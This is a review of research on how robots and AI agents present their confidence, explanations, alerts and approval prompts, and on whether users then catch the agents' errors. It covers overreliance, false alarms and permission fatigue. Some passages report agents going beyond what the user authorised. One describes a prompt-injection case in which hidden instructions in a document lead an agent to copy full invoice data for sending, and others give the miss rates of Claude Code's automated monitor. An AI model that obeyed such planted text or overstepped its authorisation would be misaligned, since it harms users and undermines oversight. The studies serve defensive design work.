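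Speech alone is also a slow way to direct someone's attention to a place. In *Advantages of Multimodal versus Verbal-Only Robot-to-Human Communication* (2023), a small humanoid robot gave people instructions on behalf of a larger mobile one. When the humanoid spoke, looked and pointed, people looked at the right place after about 1.2 seconds. When it only spoke, they took 2.3 seconds in one experiment and 2.5 in the other.

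Adding signals does not always make a message clearer. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) compared a simple set of robot signals with a richer one. With the richer set, 77% of people recognised that the robot was about to turn, compared with 33% with the simple set. But when the robot met an obstacle, 77% correctly read the simple red signal as an error, compared with 54% for the richer set, and only 28% when the richer set had no speech. The additional signals seem to have obscured the familiar meaning of a red light, which speech then helped to clarify.

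### Charts and text

Research on recommender systems has a longer history of comparing forms of presentation. In *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (2000), Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl tested 21 displays explaining a film recommendation by asking users of the site MovieLens how likely they would be to see the film. The most persuasive was a plain bar chart of ratings from people with similar tastes, with the good ratings grouped together and the bad ones grouped together. A denser chart that also showed how similar each of those people was to the user was considerably less persuasive. Because the study measured persuasion, a display could score well by making people want to see a film they would not enjoy.

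Users may prefer a presentation that they understand less well, so asking what they prefer is not enough to choose one. *Visual, Textual or Hybrid* (Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert, 2021) compared visual and textual explanations of a system's predictions. Lay users preferred the visual explanations but understood them significantly less well than the textual ones. Combining the two improved their understanding without making the explanations harder to use.

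Later results do not repeat this pattern. *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (2024) found that experts understood text better than a graph, and found no difference for non-experts. Visual explanations range from a row of bars to a network of linked items, and an expert's advantage with one may not carry over to another. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, found that the most effective type of explanation depends on both the user's expertise and the purpose of the explanation.

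The form of the explanation mattered less in *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (2024), a study of conversational search, where a system answers questions in a dialogue instead of returning a list of links. The explanations covered an answer's source, the system's confidence and the answer's limitations. On average, people rated the answers equally useful with textual or visual explanations, and more useful with no explanation. Visual explanations did better than textual ones when the explanations were accurate, but worse when they contained errors. These ratings may not reflect how informative the explanations were, since an informative warning about an answer's limitations could make the answer seem less useful.

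*eXplainMR* (2025) describes a system for teaching heart ultrasound in mixed reality, which combines real and computer-generated surroundings. When text and pictures conveyed the same message, beginners got more from labelled images with symbols such as crosses and question marks, and more experienced trainees found the detailed text redundant. Text was valuable when it added something the pictures lacked. For instance, a reminder that one chamber of the heart lies below another helped trainees work out for themselves which way to move the probe.

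### Percentages, colours, frequencies and words

People can read the number or colour in a confidence display correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose Belsare and colleagues' robot gives the bottle a confidence of 60%, meaning it estimates a 60% chance that the user wants the bottle. A user could easily mistake this for the chance that the robot will pick the bottle up without dropping it. Even if she understands the figure, it is only useful if it is calibrated, meaning that the robot is right about 60% of the time when it gives this figure.

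Percentages reveal close calls. A single box around the bottle looks the same whether the robot is 95% sure or has narrowly preferred it to a cup. But showing all the percentages did not consistently improve coordination or trust compared with showing the single box, probably because the user already knew which object she wanted and only had to see whether the robot had picked the same one. The operators who chose between plans for unmanned vehicles did not already know which plan was right, and information about uncertainty helped them reject more of the agent's bad recommendations.

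Colours are quicker to take in than numbers but less precise, since few people could distinguish 55% from 65% on a scale from red to green. Colours also have other meanings. Most people in the robot study read the red signal as an error, so a red box around a cup might lead users to think that the cup is dangerous or the robot is broken, when it only means that the robot estimates a low probability that the user wants the cup. People with red-green colour blindness may not see the difference. Belsare and colleagues printed the percentages next to the objects, which avoids both problems but adds to the clutter.

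A frequency such as "right about 7 of the last 10 bottles" describes the agent's past guesses, whereas "70% confident" leaves users to wonder where the figure came from. In Herlocker and colleagues' study, a statement of how often MovieLens had been right in the past was one of the most persuasive displays. But a past record can mislead, because it averages easy and hard cases, and the present case may be one of the hard ones. The sample size matters too, since 7 out of 10 is much weaker evidence than 700 out of 1,000. Neither Belsare and colleagues nor the search study tested frequencies, so their results don't show whether frequencies would help users judge an agent better.

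The search study compared words with a visual display of confidence and found only a slight preference for the visual display. Words are the natural choice for a language model, which already produces sentences, but they are vague, and two people may take "somewhat sure" to mean different probabilities.

### Longer answers and unearned confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested what people infer from a language model's wording. They gave multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 and short trivia questions to GPT-4o. For each answer, they calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible outputs. They then showed people the question and the model's explanation, but not the calculated confidence, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct.

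They used two measures of how good these judgements were. The first, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by the confidence people had in them and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

calibration error = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose someone is 90% confident about 60 answers, of which 60% are right, and 60% confident about another 40, of which 50% are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.22.

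The second measure, discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Both measures are necessary. If a model is right 60% of the time, a person who rates every answer 60% has no calibration error, but her ratings don't help anyone decide which answers to check.

When people were given the models' ordinary explanations, they were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal figures contained useful information about which answers were right.

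| Model | Discrimination by the model's own confidence | Discrimination by people reading its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were also generally too confident in the multiple-choice answers. They could rarely rely on their own knowledge. When they had to choose an answer themselves, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right less often than the model.

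In a second set of experiments, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues had the models express different levels of confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and give explanations of different lengths. People's confidence rose with each level the models expressed, as intended. It also rose with length, from a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", to short explanations of 24 to 34 words, to long ones, typically of about 60 to 115 words. The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement.

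A long explanation can persuade users just because it is long. This is awkward for designers, because text is the best form for giving reasons and a longer text can give more of them. A user deciding whether to check an answer may be better served by one honest sentence about the agent's confidence, with the reasons available separately.

In these experiments, the wording did not depend on the model's actual confidence. To estimate the effect of matching them, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where they happened to match, such as "not sure" when the model's confidence was low. In these cases, people's confidence was better calibrated than with the ordinary explanations, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because the analysis simulated such a system from existing responses, it does not show how people would react after using one for a while.

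The models are old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions that were hard for them, so the size of the gap may differ with current systems. The method also depends on the model's internal confidence being informative. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 tended to be overconfident, and a designer who translated their confidence scores directly into words would have passed some of that overconfidence to the user.

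## When to show information and who controls the detail

An accurate statement of an agent's confidence does not help a user who is looking elsewhere when it appears. Designers can choose from four schedules for showing information, and many systems combine them.

| Schedule | What triggers it | What it costs the user | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous display | Nothing, because it is always on | Screen space and regular glances | The user looks away or overlooks a change |
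| Explanation on request | A question from the user | The effort of noticing a need and choosing a question | The user never asks |
| Alert on exceptions | A sign that something may be wrong | An interruption | False alarms hide the real ones, or a fault triggers no alert |
| Pause for approval | An action the agent may not take alone | An interruption and a delay to the work | The user approves without reading |

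A continuous display suits information that changes often and is quick to read, such as which of R5's drives is active. It doesn't interrupt anyone, but it only works while someone is watching. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) asked eight people to supervise commercial agents on jobs such as booking travel and processing invoices. One of the agents let users take over its screen at any time, but six of the eight said they still didn't know when to check. They would have had to watch constantly to catch an error as it happened, and one participant said they would rather do the job themselves than check every step.

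### A summary first, with detail on request

Progressive disclosure means showing a summary first and keeping the detail one step away, as the phone app for R5 does. Lim and Dey recommended the same approach after their Laksa study, in which some explanations gave as many as nine reasons and one participant suggested a limit of three or four. Another found there were too many questions to choose from. Lim and Dey therefore proposed offering no more than three types of question at a time. The user would first see what the system had concluded and how certain it was, and could then ask why, look at the inputs or see the alternatives. "Why not" and "how to" questions would come after that.

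Grouping can also make an error quicker to find. If one of an agent's 16 steps went wrong, a user reading the log from the beginning may have to inspect all 16. If the display groups the steps into halves, quarters and so on, she can reach the faulty step in four choices. Zhou and colleagues expect savings of this kind, but the savings depend on summaries that reveal which group contains the error. The most common error in their study was a mismatch between what the agent listed and what it did. In one case, the agent listed a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July. A summary based on that list would look correct, so the user would have no reason to inspect the steps in that group.

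Users may also leave the detail unopened because they are busy. *User Modeling Meets Usability Goals* (Jameson, 2005) describes a guide that directed shoppers around a mall. Five people tried a version with explanations and generally liked the idea, but most said they had too little time to read the explanations and preferred to follow the directions blindly. Jameson predicted that people would learn with experience when an explanation was worth checking, but five people on one shopping trip could not test that. It is safer to put anything that could change the user's decision in the summary. For a hotel booking, that would include the dates on the final confirmation, taken from the hotel's page rather than the agent's own list.

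### When an interruption is worth it

An alert saves the user from having to watch or ask, but it interrupts whatever else she is doing. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) uses decision theory to work out when software should act without being asked, and the same reasoning gives a simple rule for alerts.

Suppose the agent that runs a cold store estimates a probability p that the door has jammed open. If it has, a warning lets the manager avoid a loss L. Interrupting her costs C whether or not anything is wrong. Without an alert, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the cost is C. The alert is therefore worth sending when:

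p × L > C

Suppose the chance of a jam is 2%, the avoidable loss is £500 and an interruption costs £3 of the manager's time. The expected avoidable loss, p × L, is £10, so the agent should alert her, for an average gain of £7. The break-even probability for an alert is 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6%.

Horvitz's version is more general. It gives a value to each of four outcomes: acting or not acting, when the user does or doesn't want the action. The threshold then becomes:

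threshold = cost of acting needlessly ÷ (cost of acting needlessly + benefit of acting when needed)

In the cold store, a needless alert costs £3 and a needed one brings a net benefit of £497, so the threshold is again 0.6%.

Horvitz applied this to LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the chance that she wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could do nothing, open the calendar or ask first. An unwanted question is less annoying than an unwanted calendar, but asking is slower than opening the calendar when she does want it. There are therefore two probability thresholds instead of one. It is best to do nothing below the lower threshold, ask between the two and open the calendar above the higher one.

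The cost of an interruption also depends on what the user is doing. If the manager is dealing with an injured worker, an interruption might cost £12, more than the £10 the alert is worth, so the agent should wait if the food won't spoil in the meantime. Horvitz found that people spent longer on long messages before they wanted help with the calendar, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with longer messages.

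### Faults the agent doesn't recognise

The alerting rule needs a probability, and an agent can provide one only for problems it can detect. The travel agent had recorded 4 July, so it had no fault to report. Theodorou and colleagues objected to relying on alerts for this reason, but conceded that a problem is often easier to notice than to diagnose.

Some agents that operate computers and phones already use this difference. *VeriOS* (2025) describes one system, OS-Kairos, in which the agent scores its confidence in each action and asks for a person when the score is low. Another, GEM, asks for a person when a situation is unlike those it learned from. Neither has to diagnose a fault first. But checking for unfamiliar situations might not have caught the wrong date, since a booking calendar is familiar. It will also produce extra false alarms, because many unfamiliar situations are harmless.

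A robot can explain itself after doing something unexpected. According to Lim and Dey's summary of a 2006 study by Kim and Hinds, people assigned less blame when an autonomous robot explained its actions. Such explanations may make a robot easier to work with, but the result does not show that they help people spot faults. They could also lead people to forgive a robot that needs repair.

In *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in HRI*, Nair, Rossi and Rossi compared giving explanations during every action with giving them only when something unexpected happened. They recruited 85 people to watch four videos of a robot moving or folding cloth. A short explanation might be "Folding the cloth", and a detailed one "Taking one end of the cloth to fold". Participants put clips from each video in order and answered questions about the robot's intentions, for a score from 0 to 8. Many failed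 the control questions, which left small groups.

| Explanations | People remaining | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 6.63 |
| Short, during every action | 10 | 7.19 |
| Detailed, during every action | 14 | 5.75 |
| Short, only for unexpected actions | 8 | 5.95 |
| Detailed, only for unexpected actions | 6 | 6.73 |

Nair and colleagues suggest using short explanations in real time and detailed ones when the robot's plan changes. The suggestion is reasonable, but their study provides almost no evidence for it. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant, and people who got no explanation outscored two of the groups that did. In the one video where the robot failed, because the cloth came unfolded, the score was 7.08 with detailed explanations of the unexpected action and 7.00 with no explanation.

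### Why most alarms can be false

When faults are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives error rates for an automated check on the actions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. A slower second stage, which reviewed the flagged actions, reduced the false alarm rate to 0.4% but increased the miss rate to 17%. Both miss rates came from only 52 actions.

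Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous and that the agent takes 100,000 actions.

| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions flagged, out of 100 | 93 | 83 |
| Harmless actions flagged, out of 99,900 | about 8,490 | about 400 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1.1% | 17% |

Even with both stages, about five alarms in six would be false.

The alerting rule can still allow a flood of such alarms, because it applies to each one separately. With the cold store's figures, a 1.1% chance of avoiding a £500 loss is worth £5.50, which is more than the £3 cost of interrupting. But a manager who has checked the door 90 times for nothing may start to ignore alerts. If she ignores half of them and each still breaks her concentration, an alert is worth only £2.75, which is less than the cost of interrupting her. A designer should therefore also count how much each false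 alarm reduces the value of later alerts.

### What people do with approval prompts

A permission prompt is an alert that the user must answer before the agent can continue. Nearly all of these prompts concern harmless actions, so people get used to them as they do to false alarms. Anthropic reported early in 2026 that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of its permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

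Most of the commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading them. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary prompt during each session. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among those who saw it early in a session and about 5% among those who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

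The testers had no files of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the decline was measured across different people rather than in the same people as they tired. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the automated alternative. Even so, people missed so many of the dangerous commands that approval prompts look like a weak safeguard.

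Developers' accounts of their own habits are consistent with this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 107 software practitioners. When asked about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

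Reading an approval prompt carefully is not enough if the prompt is uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that didn't show what a command would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

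### Fewer prompts, or better ones

The simplest remedy is to ask less often. *Magentic-UI* (2025) asks for approval before irreversible or potentially harmful actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase, but not before an ordinary web search. Claude Code's auto mode goes further by sending the refusal to the agent when its automated check blocks an action. The agent usually finds another way to do the job, so a false alarm usually doesn't interrupt the user. The user has to take over approvals only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

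Another remedy is to put more useful information in the approval prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, and it then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks innocent, so the user needs to know what the file contains.

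Hossain and colleagues tested four prompts on 80 people, each of whom made 12 decisions.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
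| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but after statistical adjustment the difference between the last two prompts could have been anything from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Both prompts also took people more than twice as long as the short description. Half of the requests were unsafe, so people had good reason to read closely. Someone who receives 50 mostly harmless prompts a day is unlikely to spend half a minute on each, so detailed prompts need to be rare.

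Users can also make some decisions in advance, but this worked badly in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another saw only the actions that an automated review referred to them. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

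People who approved every action blocked 60% of the excessive ones, compared with 54% in the automated-review group and 40% in the group with rules. Few of the rules decided anything in advance, because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask". When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action. Fewer prompts evidently don't guarantee more careful answers. Perhaps people assumed that their rules had already dealt with the risk. Some may have welcomed the extra help, since nearly everyone who was asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Yan recruited some of the third group separately, so the comparison was not fully random.

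### Checkpoints in a long task

For tasks with many steps, Zhou and colleagues extend Horvitz's approach to deciding where the agent should pause for the user to check its work. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, the chance that it gets ten in a row right is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If the user checks after five steps, there is a 59% chance that all five are right, and if they aren't, she has five steps to search instead of ten. But every check takes time. Their program works backwards from the end of the task and calculates the expected time for each possible checkpoint, including the time to check the work, find the first error, redo the steps from there and finish. It then chooses the schedule with the lowest total expected time.

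In a test with 48 people and simulated agents, these checkpoints reduced the average time to 229 seconds, from 265 with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% longer when the error came late. The method is based only on time, so a payment or a deletion would need its own checkpoint however reliable the agent is. Zhou and colleagues suggest such mandatory checks as future work.

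### Presets and personal settings

More control for the user usually means more interruptions. Jameson describes this conflict in an office that adjusts itself to its occupant, and sets out several options between asking about everything and acting alone:

- ask, and wait for an answer
- recommend an action without demanding a reply
- announce an action and carry it out after a few seconds unless the user cancels it
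- act alone, but only in situations the user has specified.

An announcement with a chance to cancel burdens the user less than an approval prompt. It also lets the action go ahead if the user has left the room, so it suits switching off a light better than deleting a file.

No single way of updating information suits everyone. Jameson and a colleague tested a website that recommended conference talks, comparing recommendations that updated automatically with ones that updated when the user pressed a button. After they improved the interface, preferences shifted towards automatic updating, but people still differed widely on almost every aspect of the system.

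This supports letting users choose, but choosing also takes effort. In Yan's experiment, people who set rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but they did not reliably save time once the time spent on the rules was included. LookOut's users could set the thresholds for asking and acting themselves, but few people would know what numbers to enter. A small number of presets is easier to understand. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system with three presets. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes. At "approve", the default, it works freely in the user's project folders but asks before riskier actions. It must always ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because such a change could alter its own permissions. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation.

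Presets for authority need limits like this one because users tend to loosen their settings. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. Anthropic found in June 2026 that nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules to let some commands run without asking them, and that most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode keeps users' narrow rules but doesn't apply the broadest ones.

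Presets for detail carry less risk because they don't change what the robot is allowed to do. Theodorou and colleagues propose ready-made views that users can adjust, which would let a developer open R5's individual actions while a visitor sees only the drives. Software could also learn a person's preferences by watching her, as LookOut did with the timing of its offers. Learning preferences this way is riskier for approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because someone who has clicked "allow" 50 times may just be tired of being asked.

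## Whether users make better decisions

Letting users adjust a display may please them but not help them spot an agent's mistakes. A display can affect at least six things, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the rest.

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | What a good result can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ratings of how pleasant or helpful the display is | People may like a display that misleads them |
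| Felt understanding | Ratings of how well people think they understand the agent | They may be mistaken |
| Tested understanding | Questions about how the agent works or what it will do next | People may not use this knowledge when they decide |
| Trust | Questionnaires | The agent may not deserve it |
| Speed | Time per decision | People may have stopped checking |
| Correct acceptance and rejection | Decisions about outputs that the researchers know to be right or wrong | People may reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one |

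*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a comparison of two interfaces for industrial decisions, asked people how willing they would be to rely on the system in later tasks. Their answers measure intention rather than behavior, since someone who says they would rely on the system may still reject its next output.

### One more correct judgment, five fewer errors caught

Two rates describe how well people sort an agent's outputs:

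overreliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

underreliance = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures overreliance as the share of an agent's errors that a person accepts. A person who accepts four of an agent's five errors has an overreliance of 80%.

Suppose an agent produces 100 outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong. The table shows how a user judges them with each of two displays, and what would happen if she accepted them all without reading them.

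| | Display A | Display B | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, out of 80 | 72 | 78 | 80 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, out of 20 | 14 | 19 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct judgments, out of 100 | 78 | 79 | 80 |
| Overreliance | 70% | 95% | 100% |
| Underreliance | 10% | 2.5% | 0% |

With display B, the user catches one error instead of six. A designer who looked only at overall accuracy would still choose B, because it produces one more correct judgment. By the same standard, the designer should prefer no checking at all, which scores 80.

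The choice between A and B depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Switching from A to B prevents six needless rejections but lets through five more errors. If an undetected error costs £50 and a needless rejection £2, the switch saves £12 and loses £250. B is better only if a needless rejection costs more than five-sixths as much as an undetected error.

The gap between the rates at which a user accepts right and wrong outputs measures how well she tells them apart. With display A, she accepts 90% of the right outputs and 70% of the wrong ones, a gap of 20 points. With display B, the rates are 97.5% and 95%, so she hardly distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones.

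*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes a real case of this kind, with an AI that was right 75% of the time. People responded correctly to its advice in 61.8% of trials with the simplest display and 66.9% with the fullest, but they would have been correct in 75% if they had always followed it. They improved with the fullest display because they followed the AI more often, and they got no better at telling good advice from bad.

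Neither rate accounts for what the user would have decided alone. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* reports that some recent studies also consider whether the user's own answer was right. An agent that gives a wrong answer has misled a user who drops a right answer to follow it, but not one who had already made the same mistake.

### What raises trust

Two well-known experiments focused on trust. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 people taking an online course in which learners graded one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted the grades to allow for harsh or inaccurate graders. Some learners saw only their final grade, some also read how the algorithm worked, and some saw all of this plus the original grades and the adjustments. They then answered questions about understanding, fairness, accuracy and trust in their graders, and Kizilcec combined the answers into a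 trust score from 0 to 6.

| What the learner saw | Trust after a lower grade than expected | Trust after a grade close to the one expected |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Final grade and explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Final grade, explanation and original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Kizilcec concludes that an interface should give people neither too little information nor too much. The evidence comes only from disappointed learners. The amount of information made no significant difference to the other learners' trust, though their average trust was lower with the explanation. The experiment also did not measure whether the grades were right. A learner with an unfair grade has good reason to distrust the system, so an explanation that increased her trust would not have helped her.

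*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tests whether an explanation needs any content to win trust. The idea came from a study of people who asked to go first at a photocopier. When the favour was small, 60% of requests without a reason succeeded. When people gave the empty reason that they had to make copies, 93% succeeded, almost the same as with a real reason.

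In their own experiment, 30 people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for a mother who dislikes salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones, such as that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten saw real ones. Two people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones. Nobody without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did.

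These groups are too small to settle the question. One of the "empty" explanations also included a claim that the recommended meal would bring the best result, which alone may have swayed people. Still, Eiband and colleagues sensibly suggest that later experiments compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none, because a benefit found only by comparison with no explanation may come from the mere presence of one.

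### Visible models and missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that added up a fixed amount for each feature. One version used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight. Some people could see the amounts, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the predicted price. All versions gave the same price for nearly every apartment.

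People who could see the two-feature model were the best at predicting the prices it would give. In the first experiment, they also had more confidence in it than people with the hidden eight-feature model had in theirs. But they did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates.

The researchers also made up a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model priced it unreasonably high, adding $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms alone. People who could see the amounts corrected this price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

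Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the figures had distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they learned there was a model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, people saw the model's price before making an estimate, and the difference returned, but a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms nearly removed it. The experiments used a single simple model, but they suggest that one relevant fact about the case can help people more than a full view of how the model works.

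*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found a weakness in earlier evidence that explanations help users. In the studies it reviewed, the AI was usually much more accurate than people. In one study of fake reviews, people were 51% accurate alone and 75% accurate with the AI, while the AI alone was 87% accurate. Anything that persuades people to follow such an AI will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't improve their judgment.

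They therefore chose three tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. They recruited 1,626 people. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw the words that had most influenced the answer scored 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the answer and confidence on any task.

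The averages combined two opposing effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes for themselves and became wary. Bansal and colleagues also tried adding an argument for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

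People's opinions again did not match their performance. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw explanations written by an expert said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

### When explanations make checking cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues reply that these experiments gave people little reason to use the explanations. Following an argument about a logic question takes about as much effort as answering it, so people may be making a sensible choice when they accept the AI's answer without checking it. If so, we should expect them to check more when checking takes less effort or is more rewarding.

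They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's path highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall, so people could check the answer by following the path.

The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares across and hard to solve unaided, but not in small or medium-sized ones. It also improved people's overall accuracy in the largest mazes. These benefits disappeared when the same path appeared as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), because people had to trace each step themselves.

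Overreliance was also lower when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If one suggestion in five is wrong and checking always leads to the right exit, a check is worth an average of 10 cents at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one, which is too little for most people to search a large maze.

The maze results show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but mazes are an unusually favourable case. Anyone can verify an answer by following a path through a maze, but a list of influential words does not prove that a review is positive. In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. But a system that can detect such a crossing could avoid recommending that exit.

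### Making people commit or wait

Another remedy is to make people think before they can accept an answer. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions, and doctors use some, such as checklists, to avoid hasty diagnoses. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs. In the first, people had to choose an answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, and could then change it. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it.

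The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI misidentified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in a quarter of the meals. The table gives the results for picking this ingredient, combining the three designs that made people think.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Commit, wait or click first |
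|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance, but people still did far worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people without an AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have lost most of the gain on the meals the AI got right, where the figures imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%. Moving from display A to display B makes the opposite trade-off. If undetected errors do the most harm, the forcing designs are worthwhile and the move to display B is dangerous.

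Buçinca and colleagues report that people liked the forcing designs less. People found these designs significantly more complex, but on average they did not trust them or want to use them significantly less. The stronger evidence is a correlation across participants: those who liked or trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. The benefit also differed between people. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work improved on the full task of choosing both ingredients, while others improved significantly only on the first choice.

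Later work generally supports prompting people to reflect, with some caution about how much. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase people's workload and worsen their performance.

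### The evidence in 2026

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups, with a correction for small samples. People with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Neither an explanation nor a statement of the AI's confidence significantly changed these results.

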